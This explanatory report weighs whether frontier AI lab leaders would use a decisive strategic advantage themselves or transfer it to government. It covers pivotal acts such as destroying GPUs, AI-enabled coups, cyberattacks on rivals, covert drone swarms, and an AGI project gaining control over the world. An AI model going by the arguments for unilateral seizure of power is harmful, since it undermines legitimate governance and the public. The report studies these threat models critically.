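# Would the leaders of a frontier AI lab use a decisive strategic advantage themselves or hand it to government?

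## What the choice is and who would face it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own. In this report, the holder is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If one of these companies had such a lead, its chief executive and the few others who can direct its strongest models would have to decide whether to use it themselves, hand control to a government, share control, or decline to use it.

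Most writing about decisive strategic advantage is about a country gaining it, usually the United States in a race with China. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, discusses only what AI could do for "state superpowers". But companies build the models, and a commenter on *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how such a lead might arise, said the first holder could very well be a research lab. The commenter wondered whether the people at Anthropic or OpenAI would use the advantage themselves or hand it to the government.

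### What counts as decisive

By Bostrom's definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage has a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his related term, "singleton", as one global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. The advantage makes a singleton possible, but the holder would still have to want one.

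*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. The paper includes will because a weapon nobody would ever use, even in revenge, is hardly an advantage. That definition suits a survey of weapons, but not a study of what lab leaders would do, because it builds in part of the answer. This report therefore uses the term for ability alone. It keeps the paper's practical test of whether the lab could halt its rivals' progress and continue its own.

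Plenty of impressive strength fails that test. The power to wreck things is one example. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from any attack that others can mount, now or later. Being far stronger than an opponent can fall short too. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose small population, with stone-age tools, has met every attempt at contact with violence. (The island is the weaker example, since no modern state has much to gain from it.)

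Capability can also be too widely spread to give anyone an advantage. KatjaGrace imagines AI systems that together outperform the rest of humanity but work for many different owners. A lab that sells access to a model on its own servers is an intermediate case, because its customers can use the model but the lab can cut them off.

### How a lab might come to believe it had one

The usual story starts with AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the steps as believers in the story see them. Models take over most of the work of improving models, so human experts no longer hold up progress. AI also helps overcome shortages of chips or energy, for instance by designing faster chips. The lab that gets there first, even by a little, can use its better models to build the next ones, so its lead grows.

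How much a small lead matters depends on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs' AI systems improve along the same curve, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the other. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom, leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A gap of that size is an ordinary commercial lead at the slower rate but could be overwhelming at the faster one.

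*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect something closer to the fast case. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the rate of AI labour. The paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and it lists a takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence among the dangers.

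Some of this had begun by 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He saw this happening across the industry. If every lab speeds up, the gap in ability between the first and second labs widens, but the second is still only months from having what the first has now. The leader has only those months to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage.

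A decisive strategic advantage requires power outside the data centre. Amadori and colleagues list possible sources, including cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, new weapons of mass destruction, defences against existing ones, coordinated drone swarms and heavily automated industry. Cyber operations are the most readily available to a lab because they need little besides computers, whereas weapons research needs laboratories and materials, and drones need factories. A lab could also use models to decide which allies to court, what to conceal and when to act.

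*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* collects the standard objections: developing weapons takes physical experiments and time as well as intelligence, new weapons often fail in the field, secrets leak, and a nuclear power may still retaliate after being attacked. A lab is further handicapped because it has no army and its buildings are on a state's territory. Most weapons it could build would therefore be what the post calls covert capabilities, which work only while others are unaware of them. The post's example is a secret drone swarm held by an AI lab.

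The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's guide that new technologies normally spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion below the guide, he added that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

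The labs have grown a great deal since 2014. Anthropic's revenue has reached an annual rate of $81 billion, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). A firm with $1 billion would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach $10 trillion, while a firm with $81 billion would have to grow about 120-fold. That is still an enormous jump, but much less far-fetched than Christiano's figure. His point about confiscation is as strong as it was then.

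### Having the advantage and believing in it

Lab leaders could not observe a decisive advantage directly. They would infer it from tests, simulations and poor guesses about everyone else. Labs do not normally know each other's position. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. He remarked that the decision "took some consideration" because it showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. But as Parekh notes, each lab measures this on its own data, so the figures are not directly comparable between companies. Governments' secrets are even harder to judge. A lab also cannot test a covert capability against the real opponent without revealing it.

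A positive test result can mislead a lab about whether it has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any testing, that a lab in this position has the advantage. Its staff run a large simulated contest against the defences of rivals and states. The test comes out positive 90% of the time if the advantage is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because the simulated defenders are too weak. A positive result would then raise the chance that the advantage is real to only about 19%.

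Take 1,000 labs in that position. The advantage is real for 50 of them, and 45 of those get a positive result. It is absent for the other 950, and 190 of those get a positive result too. So of 235 labs with a positive result, 45 have the advantage:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 19%

The leaders of such a lab would be wrong about four times in five if they took the positive result at face value. A second positive result from a fully independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that they were right from about 20% to about 52%, but it is hard to make the tests independent when the same models help to design both. To be 90% sure after a single test, the lab would need a test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

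The problem gets worse as more labs run the test. If five labs run it and none has the advantage, the chance that at least one gets a false alarm is about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵), and the lab that then acts is the one with the false alarm. A lab could also have the advantage without knowing it, but this is rare on these figures, applying to 5 of the 765 labs with a negative result.

The obvious remedy is to keep testing, but delay is risky in a race. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to use such an advantage has a strong incentive to take the first workable one, because competitors may catch up while it waits. Mateusz expects that a state pursuing an advantage that turns out to be out of reach would end up in something like the Cold War stand-off, or an actual war. A lab that used force because it wrongly believed it had a decisive advantage would have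 started a conflict with a state it could not beat.

### The options and what would change hands

**Direct use** means that the lab itself applies the capability to shape events. This ranges from outgrowing every competitor by selling better products, to shutting down rival projects by cyberattack, to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state, relying on AI instead of human supporters. **Transfer** means giving a government effective control of the models, the computing power or the decisions on their use. **Joint control** means that the capability can be used only if two or more independent parties consent. **Standing down** means declining to use or extend the capability, temporarily or permanently.

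In practice, the leaders would be choosing who holds a few concrete things. The most important are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run the model.

| | Model weights | Computing power | Staff | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Stay with the lab | The lab assigns it | Work for the lab | Lab leaders decide who may run or alter the model |
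| Transfer | The government takes them; the lab deletes or locks its own copies | The government owns it or directs its use | Key engineers work under government direction | The government issues and revokes them |
| Joint control | Encrypted, with the key split between the parties | Runs only what the parties have approved | Each party has its own inspectors | No party can act on its own |
| Standing down | Offline or deleted | Idle, or on other work | Stay, or leave with what they know | Lab leaders withdraw them |

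Because model weights are easy to copy, a lab can give a government a copy and keep the original. The government then has the model, but the lab has given up nothing. A government that receives the weights without the engineers and computers may be unable to run the model well. The lab often can't hand over the computers, because frontier labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If a lab sells a ministry use of the model but can still change it or switch it off, the lab keeps control.

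Standing down would not fully remove the advantage either. If the lab deleted the weights, its staff would still know how to train another model and could take that knowledge to another employer. Leaders could also combine the options, for example by freezing a model while they negotiate its transfer. They could not avoid choosing, because carrying on with business as usual would amount to using the advantage themselves.

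### What leaders would do and what they should do

The question in the title calls for a prediction of what a lab's leaders would do, which is easy to confuse with a judgement about what they should do. Someone might expect the leaders to hand over their models because federal agents would otherwise take them by force, and still think the handover a mistake. Someone might also think the leaders ought to hand over their models and be fairly sure that they won't. Evidence for the prediction comes from the leaders' incentives, their past conduct and the force that others can apply, while the judgement depends on the likely consequences of each course and on who, if anyone, has a right to such power.

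That right is legitimacy, which is different from the ability to use power. Someone who finds the keys to the town hall can sit at the mayor's desk but has no right to set taxes. Accountability means others can learn what a power-holder does, judge it, and correct or remove the power-holder. A club treasurer, for example, is accountable when the members can read the books, question the spending and vote in someone else.

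A person can have one without the other. A judge with a lifetime appointment holds office by right but is very hard to remove. A chief executive may answer closely to shareholders without having any mandate from the people the company's decisions affect.

Disputes about AI companies already involve both legitimacy and accountability. When Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to entrusting Amodei with so much power. That objection is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if Amodei had the right pace in mind. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is about accountability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.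 Such measures can help some people find out what a lab's leaders are doing, but they don't give those leaders the right to govern anyone.

### Where the labs stood in December 2026

The guests at the White House for that accord are a fair first guess at who would face the choice. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. It does not name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the people who could direct a lab's strongest model may also include engineers. KatjaGrace's guide distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Thousands of people work at a frontier lab, with perhaps only a handful in control.

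None of these companies' public models was clearly ahead of the others. In late November, Parekh put the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. Google was close behind. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just below the two models that then shared first place. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February.

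Which model leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a broader test of professional work, but still rated it poor at software engineering. In cybersecurity, the field where a lab could most easily turn a lead into power, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

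The leading public models were also not close to replacing a workforce. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the top two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Labs hold back models stronger than their public ones. On the measure that Pachocki published, where lower is better, Parekh reads GPT-6.2 Astra at about 0.76 and an unreleased OpenAI model at about 0.73. That gap of about 0.03 is larger than the gap of about 0.02 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Other labs also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot compare them with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still wrote of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

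As of early December 2026, no lab is known to have publicly claimed a decisive strategic advantage. This is only weak evidence that no lab has one, since a lab that did would have strong reasons to hide it. The narrow gaps between public models are better evidence, though the gaps between unreleased models could be larger.

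## The case for the lab using the advantage itself

The first argument for direct use is that the lab may have little time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He was writing about countries, but a lab's leaders could reason the same way. If they spend those months briefing ministers and waiting for a law, they may lose the advantage before they can hand it over.

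The lab also knows its model best. Its staff know which tests the model failed, which safeguards they added late, and how the model behaves without those safeguards. A government would have to learn all this, mostly from the same people, while under pressure to use the model. The government might be too slow to use it well, fall under the influence of one company or faction, or use the model against its own citizens.

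A lab that holds back may simply leave the choice to a rival with weaker safeguards or worse intentions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption", and also the "Savior's Trap". A developer believes that its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own, and concludes that the world is in more danger if it isn't first. Two labs can each believe this about the other and both speed up, although at most one of them can be right.

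The argument from haste works only if the lead is both short and decisive, which is a strong assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might dominate anyone using today's AI but not a competitor whose AI is only slightly behind. Unless capability is growing very fast, the close rival that makes leaders feel rushed is also a reason to doubt that their lead is decisive.

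### From selling to coercion

How good the case is depends on what the lab proposes to do.

| Kind of direct use | What the lab does | Whose agreement it has |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sells the model, or goods and services made with it, and reinvests the profits | Its customers' |
| Defensive work | Repairs software, develops vaccines, helps others spot dangerous AI projects | That of the people it helps, if it asks them |
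| Deterrence | Warns that it will stop anyone who uses AI to attack | Possibly nobody's |
| Coercion | Stops rivals who have attacked no one | Not that of the rivals |

Defensive work is the easiest use of the advantage to justify, because markets supply too little of it. As *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) explains, companies earn money from new software features, while a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. A lab that used its lead to fix these flaws would do work that few others are paid to do. It would also leave fewer flaws for a later, less scrupulous lab to exploit.

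Even a good repair is a decision about someone else's property if the lab makes it without asking, as it might with a hospital's computers. If the hospital requests the work, the lab is only a contractor. In either case, the lab would learn things that are also useful to an attacker, so outsiders have to trust its intentions.

### Dominance through lawful trade

A lab might become dominant through sales alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how an economy could become dominant this way. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which an early lead is self-reinforcing. The gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and the follower cannot realistically close them in time to matter.

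Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader's advantage in income per head is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the gap between leader and follower, measured in logarithms. Income per head is y, capital per head is κ, the quality of technology is x, and z is how much AI adds to the labour force. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its wider use of AI gives it three times as much effective labour per head. If both have equal capital per head, the leader's income per head is (2 × 3)^0.7, or about 3.5, times the follower's. If investors then move money to the leader until its lead in capital matches its lead in income, its income per head rises to 6 times the follower's.

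Technological leads usually fade as others copy them. In Sytsma's model they can grow anyway, even if AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

β × ρ > λx × λz

β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise shrink. If both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are each even slightly above 0.2.

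Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the gap tended to close. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This happened in 39–46% of runs with a three-month head start and 58–62% of runs with a two-year head start, depending on how quickly capital adjusted. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not real-world probabilities. AI that accelerates its own progress was present in 96% of the extreme cases, so anyone who thinks such AI is unlikely should expect far fewer of them.

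This route is attractive for a lab's leaders because they would not have to attack anyone and every customer chooses to buy. But a company may not be able to follow it. The leader Sytsma describes is a whole economy with its own government and power stations, whereas a lab is subject to a government that can tax it, regulate it or break it up. Sytsma also says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply an ability to compel others by force. Whether wealth becomes political or military control depends on institutions, deterrence and what people choose to do.

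The route is also slow, taking about ten years on average in the runs with self-accelerating AI that reached a 100-fold gap. Others would have time to respond, but late responses achieve little in the model. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, even the toughest package of restrictions on its technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in only about 12% of these cases. A rival that took the model seriously would therefore act early, when the lab still looked like an ordinary successful business.

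### Pivotal acts

Selling a safe product doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This problem is central to *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, he explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area, to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky argues that because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. If the leader holds back, or builds only something weak and harmless, one of the others will build an AGI that destroys the world. He concludes that the first group with an AGI it can control must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that prevents anyone else from doing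 so.

His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He wrote that he doesn't advocate this, and chose it to show roughly how much power a sufficient act would take. He also thought that no system weak enough to be harmless could carry out such an act.

Any plan that relies on the first lab behaving well has a serious difficulty, because the world isn't safe if five labs are careful but a sixth is reckless and can do as much damage as any of them.

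This argument is much weaker as a case for any existing lab to act. A system able to carry out a pivotal act could also kill everyone, and its makers would have to get it right on the first attempt that mattered. In the same essay, Yudkowsky said that researchers were not on course to manage this. He concluded that a lab with a sufficiently powerful AGI it could trust should use it, but he didn't expect any lab to have one.

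In his later work he looks to governments instead. In 2025 he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a website of supplementary answers. One of these, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, argues against rushing because modern techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, however good their intentions. That also weakens the argument that the lab knows its system best, since it may know more than anyone else and still not know enough to control it.

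Another answer, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), calls for a globally coordinated halt and advises policymakers convinced of the danger to give lab heads no influence. It also expresses doubt that lab heads have much power to do good. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, it argues, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and if he succeeded, another company or country would take OpenAI's place.

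The proposals made since 2022 keep the aim of the pivotal act but would have states pursue it together, so the change is smaller than it looks. *AGI Ruin* said that holding back only gains time unless progress in both hardware and software is severely halted worldwide. The book's website now argues for such a halt, including a ban on research, and MIRI also supports one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four scenarios and favoured building the means for an international halt. They judged that a US government race for dominance would carry a high risk of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad regime. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a draft treaty in fifteen articles, modelled partly on the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

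### When a cautious lab should act and when it should wait

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to be able to develop transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an international agency that tracks dangerous projects. Karnofsky assumes that both organizations mean well, are competent and trust each other, which he admits is optimistic.

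Magma should wait until it can be confident that its systems will behave as intended. In the meantime, it should work on safety, guard its models against theft, seek deals or mergers with other labs to ease the race, and give the world evidence of how large the danger is.

Karnofsky argues that once Magma has systems that are both powerful and trustworthy, it should start using them, because less careful developers are still catching up. He has mostly defensive uses in mind, which Magma would pursue both commercially and in partnership with governments. Magma would also keep improving its systems to stay ahead.

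Karnofsky reserved drastic action for cases where others seemed about to deploy dangerous systems that even the best safe AI couldn't contain. Governments would carry out anything forcible, on the agency's recommendation or orders, while Magma could lobby for action and supply technology. He wanted the world's governments to stay mostly as they were, and thought improving on them was a task for everyone, not for Magma.

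His name for the danger of waiting is "inaction risk", the risk that others deploy powerful AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that a rival's does at 15%. Acting first seems better by five percentage points. But if the lab goes ahead and the rival does too, the world faces both risks. If they are independent, the total is

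1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

Acting is better than waiting only if it cuts the risk from the rival to below about 5.6%. This is why Yudkowsky thinks half-measures are useless, and why Karnofsky's defensive work has to be very effective to be worth the risk. If the lab has underestimated its own risk and the true figure is 15%, acting gains nothing even if it eliminates the risk from the rival.

Karnofsky expected mistakes of this kind. He wanted a high bar for acting because a developer "might naturally be biased" towards thinking that the world would be better off if the developer acted first. But he could imagine advocating, as a last resort, the use of an AI system that carried a real risk of catastrophe if doing nothing looked worse.

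Karnofsky's later article *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), which covers how companies manage risk in general, argues for treating risk management like a product, with early releases followed by improvements. That works for routine safety practices, but a lab that has used a decisive advantage badly may get no chance to correct the mistake.

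### What the intention does to a lab

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to labs even planning a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group built it safely while other projects continued, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe version eventually. But he denied that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He argued that a lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

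Critch thought that a lab planning to overpower its rivals would do harm long before it carried out the plan. It would have to hire people willing to accept that aim. They would distrust other institutions, which would stop cooperating with them. As the lab grew, they would begin to distrust each other. If they ever became able to overpower their rivals, they would feel pressure to do it quickly, before those rivals could defend themselves or shut the lab down.

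The plan would also leak, since staff move between companies. Rivals who learned of it would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar danger between countries, where a state that fears the United States will use powerful AI to threaten its survival may be tempted to launch a preventive attack.

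Critch based his case on reasoning about how people in organisations behave, and offered no data on labs that had held such plans. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought an AGI lab should shut down the others by force, but he thought the leading labs hadn't adopted the idea.

Critch had suggested that these people were making a logical mistake, but one reader replied that they were just much more pessimistic about persuading governments. In the reader's words, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This seems to describe the disagreement correctly. A lab has little reason to act alone if outsiders can be persuaded in time. But if they can't, Critch has shown that acting alone is dangerous, not that it is worse than the alternative.

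Other replies make unilateral action look less useful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Critch's essay pointed out that destroying existing chips achieves little unless someone also stops new ones from being made. To keep production stopped without society collapsing, the lab would probably have to become the government, take one over or persuade one to help, and would then face the political problem it had hoped to avoid. Another reader asked why the leading lab had to stop other projects at all, when it could strengthen the world's defences and threaten only those who tried to cause harm. This alternative depends on defence keeping up with attack.

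Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), argued that many people and institutions could change the world's course together. This would take more coordination, but no one would have to gamble on a single extreme act. According to a paraphrase in the discussion of the follow-up, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would still involve politically unacceptable steps.

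### The unilateralist's curse

A lab could avoid some of Critch's problems by keeping its plans secret, but secrecy would not help with the unilateralist's curse, which affects even people with entirely good motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each takes it if they judge that it would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, one person's misjudgement is enough for it to happen. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, did so.

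If N people decide independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Take five leaders who each have a 10% chance of making this mistake:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 ≈ 41%

If any one of five leaders can act alone, and each independently judges correctly 90% of the time, the chance of the harmful act is about 40%. With ten leaders, it is 65%. To reduce the risk for a group of five to 10%, each leader would need an error rate of about 2%.

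The example assumes the leaders make mistakes independently. Real lab leaders read the same research and may consult similar models, so their errors would overlap. If their errors overlapped completely, the chance of a harmful act would be just 10%.

Five leaders could each face the choice, even though only one lab at a time can have a decisive advantage. Several could wrongly believe they had one, and a lead can pass from lab to lab, so that each in turn decides whether to act. Within a single lab, several people might be able to direct the strongest model. Lesser acts, such as an attack on a rival's computers, don't require a decisive advantage.

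Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is for each person to suppose that the decision depends on them because nobody else is willing to act, which probably means the others have seen reasons against it. In one of their examples, the random errors in people's estimates of an act's value are spread as widely as the true values. With two people, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1, instead of whenever it is above zero.

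*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through what happens when everyone reasons this way. Suppose 15 people, each right 75% of the time, separately decide whether to publish a paper that may be harmful, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If each follows their own judgement, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. Rational people who think the paper is good would each publish it with a probability of only about 15%, which cuts the risk to about 43%. But good papers would then go unpublished about 18% of the time.

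Supporters of pivotal acts can fairly say that the risk of holding back matters. In the paper's example, wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, but if Yudkowsky is right, failing to perform a necessary act could mean extinction. The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good act, as Bostrom and colleagues note of vetoes in the UN Security Council. The curse therefore shows that a leader's confidence that acting is right is poor evidence when others in the same position disagree, but not that a lab should never act alone.

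With the same 15 people, a majority vote would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time, far less often than separate decisions would. But lab leaders can vote only on a plan they all know about, and a lab whose advantage depends on secrecy could lose that advantage by telling the others.

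## The case for handing it to a government

The main argument for handing a decisive strategic advantage to a government is that states already decide who may use force. Police officers with a warrant may break down a door, which a company may not do however good its reasons. A democratic government also has rules for choosing and replacing its leaders, courts that can overrule them, and generals who are supposed to refuse illegal orders. A company's board only oversees a business. If it does that badly, the state can step in, but nobody could if the business had become stronger than the state.

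Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026) that a state can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. He was writing after Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with a working main gun. Smith thought that if Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. Smith called Amodei a friend and disliked the administration's conduct, but still thought Anthropic should submit to the government.

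That argument applies to any state. Smith wrote that no state, democratic or otherwise, would let such a rival emerge. This helps predict what governments will do, but it doesn't show that they deserve the power. For the moral case, Smith relied on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom he quoted at length. Thompson argued that the president is elected, while Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public. The moral case therefore supports handing the capability to a democracy, and its strength depends on how well that democracy controls the officials who receive it.

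### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the case in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared letting a startup develop superintelligence with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and pointed out that society had already decided who should command the military. He considered it radical to leave such a weapon with private chief executives and hope they became benevolent dictators.

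Aschenbrenner thought a lab's chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government without help from employees, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also worried about the employees, because labs had so few internal controls that an unvetted one could go rogue unnoticed.

He called his argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred institutions that had lasted to ones designed from scratch. The US military already has the force to seize power, but laws, courts and officers' loyalty to the constitution prevent it, and nobody suggests giving companies nuclear weapons as a counterweight. The special governance structures of AI labs, by contrast, had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He named no lab, but OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

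The comparison is fair, but American institutions have held during a period when every coup needed thousands of people to cooperate. If AI can replace a lab's employees, it can replace soldiers and civil servants too, so an officer's refusal to follow an illegal order may no longer matter. The institutions' two-century record, though good evidence about governments run by people, is therefore weaker evidence about a government that can do without most of them.

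Aschenbrenner imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would pay, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because even the vice-president hadn't known about the Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned bomber technology into the 707 airliner.

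Such a venture would transfer the advantage to the government only if the government could direct the models. Aschenbrenner noted that companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon. A lab that became a contractor and kept the weights would have far more power than any nuclear weapons contractor has had.

He offered all this mainly as a prediction. He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone liked it or not. He wasn't confident that it would be competent, but he was confident that leaving the job to startups would be worse. The labs were still separate companies in December 2026, but his deadline had not passed.

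Aschenbrenner himself was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund by October 2025, according to a Fortune profile by Sharon Goldman (2025). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, points to a tension in the original essay. Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector but calls for what the reviewer considers America's largest peacetime nationalisation of industry.

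Aschenbrenner complained that almost nobody was working on the project's design, but some people have. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government takes direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features for the project.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, answered both him and Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He agreed that it was crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies but saw no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. "Nobody is qualified," he wrote. He also thought AI was more like industrialisation than a bomb. Industrialisation produced terrible weapons too, he argued, but free societies restricted particular weapons and uses without letting governments requisition every factory. He added that if Anthropic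 wouldn't sell to the military on acceptable terms, half a dozen competitors might.

Patel's last point works well for AI as it was in 2026, but not for a lab with a decisive strategic advantage, because the government would have no comparable supplier to turn to. Patel accepted that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use.

### How a company could become a world government

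William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar carry the argument further in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe it as work in progress, and hold its recommendations weakly. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose wishes the AGI will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including the power to change the AGI's rules.
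2. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Unless others stop the project quickly, it gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army and disarm every other military without bloodshed.
3. From then on, the project decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. It has become a world government in fact, whatever its legal status.
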